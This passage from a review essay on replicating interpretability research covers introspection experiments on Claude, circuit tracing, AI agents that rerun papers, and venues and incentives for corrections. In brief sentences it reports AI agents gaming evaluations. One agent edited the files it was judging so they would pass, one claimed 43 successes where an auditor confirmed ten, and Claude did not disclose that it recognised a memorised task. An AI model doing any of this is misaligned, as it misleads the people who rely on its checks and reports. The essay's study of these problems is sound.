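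Several open models also report injections, and they almost never report one when nothing was injected. This makes Claude's 20% detection rate more believable as a description of its behaviour, and nothing in the open-model results suggests that Lindsey's measurements were wrong. The results do count against the idea that only Claude can detect injections, although Claude may do it better or more consistently.

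Differences in what the researchers measured explain much of the rest, since a model could pass any one of their tests and fail the others. Lindsey required a model to report the injection and name the concept in its own words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read probabilities that would seldom have shown up in sampled answers, and Zou and colleagues asked only for a position.

The outside work narrows what a success in Lindsey's experiment can show. If an open model can say "yes" and name the right concept without recognising that the concept was injected, then passing the test does not prove recognition in any model, including Claude. But experiments on Llama or Qwen cannot show whether Claude passed in that way.

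Another of Lindsey's experiments gives some reason to think that the content matters in Claude. Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident, but was less likely to do so if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into its earlier activations, before asking the question. Lindsey also injected the vector for a random other word as a control, and the effect appears to be specific to the matching concept. Still, the altered activations might just have made "bread" seem less out of place, without Claude recognising any earlier intention.

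The most direct check would be to run the mismatch test on Claude Opus 4.1, using the layer and strength that worked best and stopping the injection before the question. If Claude said "yes" much more often when the question named the injected concept, its reports would depend on the content, but if it said "yes" equally often either way, the content-agnostic account would probably apply to Claude too. Adding the misleading prompts of Singh and colleagues would show whether Claude can distinguish an injection from odd text. Even if Claude passed both tests, we still wouldn't know whether it represents its own states in the strong sense that Singh and colleagues require.

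Only Anthropic, or anyone it gave access to the model's activations, could run these tests. Anthropic could allow a more limited check without sharing the weights by publishing the "yes" and "no" logits for the original questions and controls, with and without injection. Outsiders could then see whether injection merely weakened Claude's confidence in every answer.

### Circuit tracing on a problem with a known answer

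Lindsey's method was easy to copy, but the claim was about Claude. When a claim is about a method, outsiders can try the method on an open model whose workings they already partly understand. They did this with circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025.

Circuit tracing uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, the transcoder takes the input to the MLP and uses a small number of active features to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Researchers can replace the MLPs with the transcoder and draw an attribution graph, which shows how, on one prompt, the features influence one another and the model's answer.

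For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained its own transcoder on GPT-2 small, with about 590,000 features, and wrote its own code to build the graphs. It chose a task that Hanna and colleagues had studied in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that promote years after the start year and suppress earlier ones.

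Goodfire selected the features with the most influence on the model's ten likeliest answers and calculated how much each feature promoted every possible year. If a feature in layer ℓ has activation a and writes the vectors dᵢ to its own and later layers, its effect on year t is

a (Σᵢ dᵢ)·uₜ, summed over layers i ≥ ℓ

where uₜ is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit for t.

The method did find features for larger numbers, including one that was active before the largest values in lists of prices and percentages as well as dates. But the most influential feature promoted large numbers regardless of the first year. It could promote 62 even when the first year was 90, so it cannot make the comparison alone. Another feature was active only when the first year was between 6 and 14, and mainly promoted years from about 10 to 30. The comparison might be divided among many narrow features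 like this one, whereas each of Hanna's neurons covered a wide range of years.

This difference may come from the transcoder or from how Goodfire chose the features. Goodfire used one prompt, with the year 1711, and picked the clearest examples by hand. Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Repeating Goodfire's selection with other years would help separate the two explanations. Goodfire regards the result as a successful replication that also hints at differences in how transcoders break up a computation. The result supports the claim that circuit tracing can find relevant features in another model, but does not test what Anthropic found with the method in Claude.

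Researchers studying introspection have no equally well-understood example to test their methods on. Ferrara's fine-tuned model partly meets this need. It learned in training to report interventions, so a sensitive test should detect that ability. But it cannot show whether a test would also pass models that merely say "yes" when something disturbs them. To check that, researchers would need a model that they know responds this way without recognising the injection.

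## What a replication needs, what it costs and what AI agents can do

Nanda reinterpreted Othello-GPT's board with the very network that the original team had trained, whereas outsiders had to test the introspection claim without access to Claude. The main cases differ a good deal in what outsiders could get and what they used:

| Claim | Materials available | What the correction used | Used the original network? |
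|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | Code, test data, public GPT models | All of these | Yes |
| Othello-GPT's board is nonlinear | Code, data, trained network | The trained network | Yes |
| A circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2's performance on indirect objects | List of heads, public GPT-2 | Both | Yes |
| ROME cannot edit certain facts without destroying the model | Code, formula, public GPT models | The code compared with the formula, then new edits | Yes |
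| Attention is not explanation | Code | The code and retrained classifiers | No |
| Small networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices | Description of the task and network | Newly trained networks | No |
| High auto-interpretability scores show what a network learned | Description of the method | Pythia models and new SAEs | No |
| Some crosscoder latents belong to one model only | Training objective | Gemma 2 2B and new crosscoders | No |
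| Claude's latents mean what their descriptions say | Paper and examples | Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs | Not available |
| Claude can report injected concepts | Description of the procedure | Llama, Qwen and other open models | Not available |

Four of the ten corrections used the original network. Othello-GPT's team had to release its network for this to be possible, but the other three claims were about GPT models that other organisations had already published. A team's choice of model may therefore matter as much as what it releases afterwards.

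Outsiders needed only the paper when the claim was about a method, or about any network trained on a certain task, because they could train their own networks. The paper alone was not enough to settle the two claims about Claude. Only the ROME error required released code to find, because the published formula was correct.

We cannot tell from the table how much open materials increase the number of corrections, because it includes only claims that somebody corrected. Suppose researchers publish 100 claims with open materials and 100 without, and 20 in each group are wrong. If outsiders catch half the errors in the open group and one in 20 in the closed group, the record will contain ten corrections of open work and one of closed work. A reader who judged by corrections would think the open work was wrong ten times as often, although both groups have the same error rate. The claimed number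 of exclusive latents in Claude 3 Sonnet is a real example of a result that no outsider can check directly.

### What the corrections cost

Nanda's main results on Othello-GPT took about 20 hours of one person's time, on a network small enough for modest hardware. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, for each SAE in their sanity checks. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of $2 an hour for the more powerful H100. At that rate, each SAE would cost $24. The independent test of introspection in Llama-3.1-405B needed a rented machine with eight H100s, which would cost $16 an hour.

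These sums are small because someone else had paid to train the models. Repeating machine-learning research in full can cost far more. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report, SAI estimated that a complete rerun would cost a median of about $8,900. Of 105 papers, 17 would cost more than $100,000 to rerun, including one at nearly $2.2 million.

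Salunkhe and colleagues spent an average of $12.21 per attempt because they picked the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's central claim. Corrections in interpretability usually resemble these targeted tests. Hase and colleagues needed 652 facts and two public models to test the causal-tracing claim, and did not need to rebuild either model.

### How much code is public, and how much of it works

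Far more AI researchers share code than a decade ago. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both open code and data rose from 11% to 64%.

From this they estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, but the evidence for that figure is weak. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of seven papers with code and data, and five of fifteen with data only. The estimate applies those success rates to the whole field. Even if sharing code made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time in samples this small.

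Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what an agent could download. A third offered code, data and weights, 44% offered code but no weights, and 13% had no code. The rest were theoretical or depended on something inaccessible. These counts don't separate out interpretability papers. In interpretability, missing weights matter less if the paper is about a public model and more if the authors trained their own probe or SAE.

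Public code is often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen empirical papers with their code. Of these papers, 87 had released some code, but only eight had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Interpretability has the same problem. In January 2026, the repository for a paper on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for its probes and for its tests against attacks. The repository for another paper, on how models represent characters' beliefs, contained a notebook that would not open.

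### Shared tools

Interpretability researchers can often avoid a paper's own code, because they share a set of general tools:

- TransformerLens is a programming library that gives every activation in many open models a standard name, so that a researcher can record or overwrite it in a few lines.
- NNsight does a similar job for almost any network. It can also send an experiment to a shared server that hosts a large model, which spares the researcher from renting GPUs.
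- Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a latent, read the texts that activate it most and try steering with it.
- Gemma Scope supplies hundreds of trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.
- Pythia's developers released 154 saved versions of each model, including the untrained one that Heap and colleagues used.

These tools have led much of the field to study the same few models, so a result that replicates on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia may still fail on other models. A shared library can also spread an error, as EasyEdit did with ROME.

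### Agents that rerun experiments

AI agents can now do much of the work of replication, such as installing software, fixing broken code and running experiments. When the released code is known to work, recent models reproduce the published results so reliably that CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this task, is no longer useful for comparing them.

Salunkhe and colleagues ran a harder test on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. They chose one result from each paper in advance and gave each agent whatever the authors had released. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, then traced every number to the run that produced it. The best agent at each level of release reproduced the chosen result for 41% of the papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code.

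These rates probably understate what agents could do by late 2026. To save money, the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini and ran each of its four agents only once per paper. It also had no human reproductions for comparison, so problems in the papers may have caused some of the failures. The agents rarely ran out of resources, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget. The most common mistake was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents also judged their own results unreliably, with one claiming 43 successes when the auditor confirmed ten.

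In a much larger effort, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, invited volunteers to use their coding agents to reproduce papers accepted by ICML. The effort ran for 19 days in July and August 2026. Participants published a logbook of their experiments for each paper, and an automated judge checked it (*ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). According to a published summary of Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

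SAI's results look worse. It reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 105 papers it finished. But SAI measured the share of each paper's claims that it reproduced, and part of the shortfall came from experiments it never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Excluding those experiments, it reproduced between 42% and 50% of the median paper's claims. Four papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

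Agents that test the same claim can also reach opposite verdicts. In a forum thread started by ProCreations, another user counted 405 claims that one logbook had verified and another had falsified. One claim was that a mathematical result holds for a range of values up to and including 2/3. The first agent tested 2/3 and found that the result failed there. The second tested smaller values and found that it held, attributing a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. Both had run real experiments, and the judge graded each logbook on the evidence in it, so a "verified" label means only that a claim passed the tests an agent chose.

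The challenge's rules also limit what its replications can show about interpretability. Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, allows them to replace a closed model with a similar open one if the model is not the paper's research contribution. But interpretability claims are often about a specific model, so a replication on a different one may not test the original claim.

### Judging interpretability research by running it

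In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, including SAI's co-founder Tan, built an agent to evaluate interpretability research. The agent, based on Claude Code, uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions fit the evidence, whether the code runs and gives the reported results, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

An AI agent evaluated 30 pieces of research, and one of three human experts evaluated each piece with the same checklist. AI agents had produced 20 of the pieces, of which ten were replications of known results and ten were answers to open questions. The other ten were repositories written by people. The evaluating agent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the judgements, but on only about 45% when it could not run the code. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 that they had missed. The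 experts took an average of 2.2 hours per piece, while the agent usually took less than 30 minutes for agent-written research and about an hour for the human repositories.

The comparison favours the agent somewhat. The agent evaluated everything three times, and an item failed if any run failed it, whereas a single expert checked each piece once. More attempts will find more problems but also raise more false alarms. The experts rated the agent's reports above 4.7 out of 5, but they had co-written the paper.

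Many of the extra findings were things people miss because checking is tedious. One report gave a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the agent got 0.72 because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. The agent also caught conclusions that contradicted the reported numbers, such as a claim that a circuit was "strongly" supported when it retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

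Bai and colleagues say that the 20 failures only the experts noticed involved judgements of interpretation and scope. In one, a neuron's effect was reported as an average over a whole task but came from translation alone. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, until the team restricted its access.

Other evidence also suggests that agents are good at comparing a paper with its code. The agent that Iversen and colleagues used raised 609 discrepancies. Machine-learning researchers checked 120 of them and judged only 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. The check did not measure how many real problems the agent missed. The mismatch between ROME's formula and its code is the kind of error such an audit is meant to find.

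Most of the other corrections needed more than rerunning the published experiments. An agent that reran the Othello-GPT probes would have got the published error rates, because the code and the numbers were correct. The correction depended on somebody thinking of the labels "mine" and "yours". Agents could help more with tests on new inputs, since trying a latent for "coffee" on hundreds of similar-looking words is easy to automate. But Bai and colleagues' agent sometimes checked only whether early layers did roughly the same job in another model, which the experts thought too shallow.

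### Why matching a published explanation is a weak test

Agents can also do the interpreting themselves. One way to test how well they do this is to give an agent a circuit that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for six published circuit analyses, including two of the indirect-object task. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 prompts. It could examine attention, patch activations and write new prompts, and it used an average of 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

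The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust such scores. The published answer used for scoring may be doubtful. One attention head in Pythia-160M had been labelled a "previous token" head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would score lower despite being correct. The score also ignores how the agent reached its answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as careful testing.

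Claude might also have remembered the answer. When the team asked it about the indirect-object circuit without any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their roles. A reader of its reports could easily have missed this possibility, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and had mostly avoided the original paper's terms in its explanations.

To see whether Claude was using the evidence, the team replaced each experimental result with

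(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that Claude was not relying on memory alone. Below 0.7, Claude may have remembered the answer or detected the real pattern through the noise.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads in five of the tasks, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. Human experts' groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, random groupings scored −0.28 to −0.18, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test can show that an agent has grouped the right heads together, but not that it has described them correctly, because a wrong label for the whole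 group wouldn't change the score.

Researchers can also avoid memorised answers by testing agents on circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the role of each component was known. They left out the indirect-object task because agents might remember it. The best agent sorted 79% of the components correctly into five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common one. Its written descriptions were less accurate, and no model's descriptions scored above 0.59 out of 1.

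The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses. They failed more often when testing them, because the test was incomplete, the code crashed or the results were inconclusive. This is a serious weakness in a replicator, whose main job is to test somebody else's hypothesis. Khan and colleagues' agents also did well on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly. But an explanation of that circuit had already been published, so Claude may have seen it before.

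## Venues, credit and incentives for corrections

A correction has little effect if the people who rely on the original claim never see it. The venue largely determines who checks the correction and who reads it, and the credit outsiders can expect affects whether they write it up.

### Where corrections appear

Someone who wants to correct an interpretability claim has several channels to choose from:

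| Channel | Who checks the correction | Who is likely to see it | Connection to the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conference (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR) | Anonymous reviewers, within a few weeks | Researchers across machine learning | A citation |
| Specialist workshop, such as BlackboxNLP | Reviewers from the subfield | Mostly specialists | A citation |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal | Reviewers, in public, with time for revisions | Fewer people, unless a conference also presents the paper | A citation |
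| ICLR's blog-post track | Reviewers | Conference attendees and blog readers | A link from the post |
| Public comment on OpenReview | Nobody | People who open the paper's review page | It appears on the paper's own page |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Readers, after publication | Many AI safety researchers, fewer others | A link from the post |

Large conferences give a correction the most prestige, and they accept some. Hase and colleagues published their test of causal tracing at NeurIPS in 2023, a year after ROME appeared there, and ICLR accepted Heap and colleagues' study of random networks for 2026. But peer review does not settle disputes. Lan and colleagues point out that the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication had both passed peer review, and that it took a third paper to show how they fit together.

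When a correction appears only in a newer paper that cites the older one, readers of the older paper will not learn about it unless they search through every paper that cites the one they are reading. For a famous paper, that can mean thousands of titles.

OpenReview, the website where ICLR reviews papers in public, comes closest to solving this problem because comments appear beside the paper they criticise. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, a position paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that few people see these comments and that they have little influence. Schaeffer had posted one arguing that an ICLR 2025 submission suppressed contradictory evidence. By their account, the area chair rejected the submission, but someone overruled that decision and the conference gave the paper a spotlight. No independent expert has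 judged the dispute.

ICLR also reviews blog posts in a separate track, which it started in 2022 for discussion of papers it had already published. The track suits short critiques that wouldn't fill a paper.

Forums are the fastest channel, and in AI safety many of the relevant people read them. Lan and colleagues see the discussions on LessWrong as evidence that a community will check published work without being paid to. They also say that much criticism gets lost because it is scattered over blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find it and site owners can delete it.

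Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform on which each claim, such as the linear representation hypothesis, would have its own page collecting replications, failures and objections. The platform would also record the assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone showed that one of these was wrong, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. This would connect corrections to claims much more precisely than citations do, but it would work only if many researchers used the platform, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any users when they wrote.

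### From a blog post to a workshop paper

The correction of Othello-GPT was published through two of these channels. Nanda first published it as a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, whose title made clear that it was a correction. In December 2023, Nanda and colleagues published the longer version at BlackboxNLP, a workshop in Singapore on analysing neural networks that process language. Belinkov, whose review of probing classifiers sets out many of the problems with evidence from probes, was one of the editors of the proceedings.

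The paper gained formal review, more systematic tests, a co-author from the original team and a permanent place in the literature, but it became harder to recognise as a correction. Its title, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, mentions neither Othello nor the earlier claim. The abstract says prior work had suggested nonlinear models of the board, but it presents the new result as "a closely related linear representation", which sounds more like an extension than a disagreement.

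A specialist workshop suits this kind of work because its reviewers know the methods, but its audience is small. In 2025, BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* listed 28 full papers, while NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions. Someone who had heard that Othello-GPT's world model was nonlinear, and who didn't follow Nanda's blog or this workshop, could easily have gone on believing it.

### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

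Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018, giving researchers who mainly want to check a published result their own venue. In the early editions, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), those editions were especially useful for training early-career researchers, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around them.

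The organisers then tried to make the work count for more in researchers' careers. They first published the reports in ReScience, a journal for reproductions, and moved to TMLR in 2023 because it was more prestigious and easier to find in indexes. In 2025 they held their own conference at Princeton. In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, the first time a major machine-learning conference had given it a track.

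NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes an unusual procedure:

1. The authors submit their study to TMLR, which must accept it, with minor revisions at most, by 30 September 2026.
2. The track's committee checks that the paper fits the theme and decides whether it will be a talk or a poster.
3. The authors present it at the conference in Sydney, between 6 and 13 December.

The papers remain TMLR papers and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. The reproducibility papers appear only in Sydney, although NeurIPS 2026 also takes place in Atlanta and Paris. The track therefore gives authors an audience and a line on their CV, but not quite the same credit as a NeurIPS paper. In return, their reviewers have time to ask for changes, and the conference doesn't have to find thousands of extra reviewing hours.

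Successful reproductions are as welcome as failed ones, which matters because a venue that accepted only failures would give replicators a reason to look for failures. The call also covers studies that extend a claim to new settings, as long as reproducibility is their main subject.

Decisions were due by 7 October, but no list of accepted papers seems to be public yet, so it isn't clear how many are about interpretability. TMLR has published suitable work, including a paper on *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024). *Competition of Mechanisms* examines what happens inside a model when its prompt contradicts a fact it has learned, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model can either recall the fact or copy the false statement, and Ortu et al. identified attention heads that seemed to specialise in recall.

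Wiegman and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that strengthening several of these heads together could improve factual accuracy more than their separate effects would suggest. They also reinterpreted the heads as regulators of copying, which discourage the model from repeating a false statement in the prompt and encourage it to repeat a true one. A second study, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), set out to verify the same findings independently. Interpretability papers rarely receive two separate reproductions within about a year.

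Neither study would fit the 2026 track, though, because the call covers claims published in top conferences and journals since 2025. This rule would also exclude new corrections to most of the claims discussed so far. ROME, Othello-GPT and the main SAE papers are older. Lindsey's paper on introspection in Claude dates from 2025, but Anthropic published it on its own website. If the track keeps this rule, it will probably help more with conference papers from the next few years than with the industry reports that have shaped much of interpretability.

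Interpretability research can also reach the conference through the Journal Track, which NeurIPS (2026) announced with 88 papers from three journals. These include *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the TMLR study of whether different circuits for one task really differ. That paper questions how researchers find circuits but doesn't present itself as a reproduction. Authors have to choose between the two tracks, and those who can describe their work as a new finding may prefer the one that doesn't label it a reproduction.

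### The proposal for a refutations track

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences go further by creating a track for work showing that a published paper is wrong or misleading. This track would have the same prestige as the main one.

A conference can do very little when someone finds a serious error in a paper. Journal editors can attach a correction to a paper or retract it, but the large machine-learning conferences generally have no standing editorial board and no way to attach an erratum, and they cannot make authors withdraw a paper after acceptance. Authors rarely withdraw voluntarily, even when they admit the mistake.

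As a result, knowledge about errors ends up in online comments and social media posts. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into vectors, has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the other author's results could not be reproduced. Readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from several websites. Another researcher found that a new optimiser had looked good because its authors had tuned the baseline badly. He wrote about it only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper on it.

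One of their examples is close to interpretability. A *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS spotlights reported that networks trained to track their own position develop representations like those in mammals' brains. The measurements could be reproduced, but Schaeffer and others later argued that the task did not explain them, because the researchers had built the representations in through subtle design choices.

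Cases like this are the main reason they prefer "refutations and critiques" to "reproducibility". Unlike a reproduction, a critique can accept the result and dispute the assumptions, the comparison or the conclusion. The mine/yours finding, for example, didn't contradict any of the original Othello-GPT measurements. The difference has narrowed since they wrote, because the 2026 reproducibility track welcomes new insights about a claim as well as repeated experiments. But a purely conceptual objection, or a proof that the evidence fits two explanations equally well, would still be hard to submit there.

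Reviewers for the proposed track would check whether the original authors had a chance to respond, and those authors would take part in the review. The track would accept only critiques of a central claim in an influential paper, and would exclude personal attacks and minor complaints. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it addresses, as a journal does with an erratum. Double-blind review might not be possible, because a critic sometimes has to cite public exchanges in which both sides are named.

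Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques get too little attention. They compare a well-known 2019 paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) with a critique in the online journal *Distill*. The critique has 2% as many citations as the original. This is weak evidence because it is a single pair and the original was exceptionally famous. Almost any follow-up, critical or not, would have far fewer citations. A fairer test would compare critiques with other follow-up papers of similar quality and age.

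Their case relies on anecdotes, as they acknowledge, and several of the disputes involve their own research, so it is difficult to tell how common such problems are. The proposal does have a precedent in the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 because its ordinary reviewing standards gave researchers too little reason to work on them. As of December 2026, no major conference appears to have adopted the refutations track, and the reproducibility track is the closest equivalent.

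### Objections to the proposal

Good corrections do get into the main conferences. Hase's and Heap's papers did, and a 2021 critique that re-evaluated more than a dozen well-known results in reinforcement learning won an award. But we don't see the corrections that reviewers rejected or that nobody submitted. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who chose TMLR because it explicitly invites reproductions, and who still had to argue hard against reviewers who didn't care about the original paper.

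Critics might also fill such a track with weak or hostile papers. Famous authors would be the most attractive targets, because reviewers would judge a critique partly by the influence of the work it attacks. Critiques can also be wrong. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues claimed that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. Strict reviewing and a formal reply would reduce this risk but make every submission more work.

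The most serious practical problem seems to be the supply of reviewers. To judge a critique, a reviewer has to understand two papers and may need to look at code from both. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences can't solve the problem of flawed papers by reviewing submissions more carefully, because there are too few qualified reviewers. The same shortage would limit their proposed track. It would need fewer reviewers than a general reform, since it would deal only with influential papers that someone had already examined, but those reviewers would have to be better informed than most.

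A track that gave prestige to refutations but not to openness could be unfair to authors who share their work, and could lead researchers to release less. Schaeffer and colleagues released a sample submission with their proposal, a critique of a paper that ICLR 2025 had selected for a talk. They used the criticised authors' own code for part of the analysis, and the critique would have been harder to write if that code had been private.

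Vague writing also protects claims from refutation. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in 2020 that nobody could refute a privacy method called InstaHide, because the paper introducing it never defined "private". An interpretability paper that says a latent "relates to" deception is safe from refutation for the same reason. Reviewers could offset both problems by counting precise claims and released materials in a paper's favour when they first review it. Critics could also help by openly acknowledging when the original team made the criticism possible.

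### Do citations fall after a failed replication?

If researchers lost much of their influence when a claim failed, they would have a strong reason to check it before publication. Most of the direct evidence on whether they do lose influence comes from psychology, where large replication projects have produced enough failures to study.

*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate. It estimated that a published failure was associated with 14% fewer citations on average over the 14 years after publication, and the gap grew with time. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* looked at 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015, and compared the failures with the successes. Failure reduced citations by 5% to 9%, which was not significantly different from zero.

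These results differ less than they seem to. An effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and the second study was smaller and probably had fewer years to observe a gap that grows slowly. Both suggest the average effect is modest.

Citation counts also do not show whether the citing authors agree with a paper. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* examined four prominent findings that large multi-laboratory studies had strongly contradicted. After these contradictions, favourable citations generally fell only slightly and unfavourable ones rose only slightly.

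One reason may be that few people hear about the replication. In the study of 98 articles, fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original also cited its replication. If a paper would normally receive 100 citations a year, a 14% decline would leave 86, and at a rate of 3%, only two or three of those would also cite the replication.

The same numbers may not hold in machine learning. Researchers there often run one another's code, so they may discover a failure without reading about it. They also cite papers for different reasons. Someone who uses ROME as a baseline will cite it whether or not they believe it shows where a model stores facts.

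*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that machine learning papers whose results others could replicate received at least as many citations as those whose results they couldn't, and that papers that shared code tended to be cited more. This counts against the suspicion that unreliable papers attract the most attention. It doesn't show that citations fall after someone publishes a failed replication, or that releasing code causes citations, since well-resourced teams may both share code more often and write better papers. Raff and colleagues note that very few studies have looked at incentives for rigour in machine learning. For interpretability, nobody seems to have measured how a correction affects the original paper's citations.

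### What correctors stand to gain

Reimplementing someone else's experiments is very slow and "often not very much rewarded", according to a researcher who worked on the study that found circuit scores to be fragile. In the forum thread *Where are the AI safety replications?*, the researcher says they did it mainly because the work also produced a software library. They also suspect that many AI safety papers contain important bugs that nobody notices, because most people who reproduce a result just run the released code.

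Useful checks can also be lost because the people who run them don't think they are worth publishing. Another participant in that thread had repeated a well-known experiment in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways, but with one common type of insecure command removed from the training data. The effect remained, which helped test a rival explanation, but the only record of this check was a comment on Twitter.

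Lan and colleagues call this "cleaning work" and think it gets less time because researchers face deadlines for novel papers. Their platform would give people public portfolios of reviews, negative results and small corrections, like the GitHub contributions programmers can show employers. This would help only if employers and admissions committees came to value such portfolios.

Paying people to check papers might work sooner. In *zroe1's shortform*, a junior researcher reported that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate, and that one was "mostly false" and had good statistics only because its evaluation was very specific. The researcher thought that 10 to 25 hours was enough to judge how solid a paper was, and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. One reader replied that they would probably give at least $100,000 to an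 organisation that did this well.

Another reader offered $500 for a replication, with $250 for a good-faith attempt and $250 more if a third party agreed that the paper had failed to replicate. A replicator who worked 10 to 25 hours would earn $20 to $50 an hour for a failed replication but $10 to $25 for a successful one. These terms create a mild bias towards finding fault. A better scheme would pay the same for either result and have the third party judge the quality of the work.

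When readers asked which paper was mostly false, zroe1 declined to name it. This is understandable for someone at the start of a career, but without the name, other researchers will keep using the paper and its authors can't defend it. Because nobody can check the accusation, it is also poor evidence that the literature is unreliable.

Second Look Research, which ran a fellowship for replicating AI safety papers in the summer of 2026, has tried to make the work suitable for beginners. It plans to rerun its past replications whenever a major new model appears, at a cost of up to about $5,000 each. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the group says experienced researchers avoid such work because it is "not incentivized" and unlikely to become a full publication. The group hopes a trusted undergraduate can do it with some supervision.

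Cheaper experiments remove only part of the work of correcting a claim. The fellows found that writing up a result could take longer than the engineering, because they had to decide which findings mattered and explain them clearly. If junior researchers do most of the checking, the people who find errors will often be those who have the most to lose from an argument with a senior author. Schaeffer and colleagues add, from their own experience, that a junior researcher who can't reproduce a famous result is likely to blame themselves first.

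### Original authors and laboratories

Authors have little to lose by ignoring a correction, because no conference will make them add a note to their paper. They can dismiss a critical blog post because, unlike their paper, it hasn't passed peer review, and then wait for people to lose interest.

Some authors respond much better, and it seems to do them no harm. Wattenberg co-wrote the paper that replaced his team's account of Othello-GPT. Chanin tested the SAE benchmark he had helped build and recommended dropping two of its measures. Heap and colleagues changed their paper's title when the evidence supported a weaker claim. All of them received credit for the improved version. An author who joins a correction early can also make sure it doesn't claim too much.

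A company that publishes on its own website doesn't need a conference's approval, and one that keeps its models private is hard to check. A company may also have a commercial interest in a method, as Goodfire did when it sold access to steering with SAE latents. But a company that relies on a method for its own safety work loses time and money if the method is poor. That may be why Google DeepMind's team published its disappointing results with SAEs and explained why it was changing its research direction.

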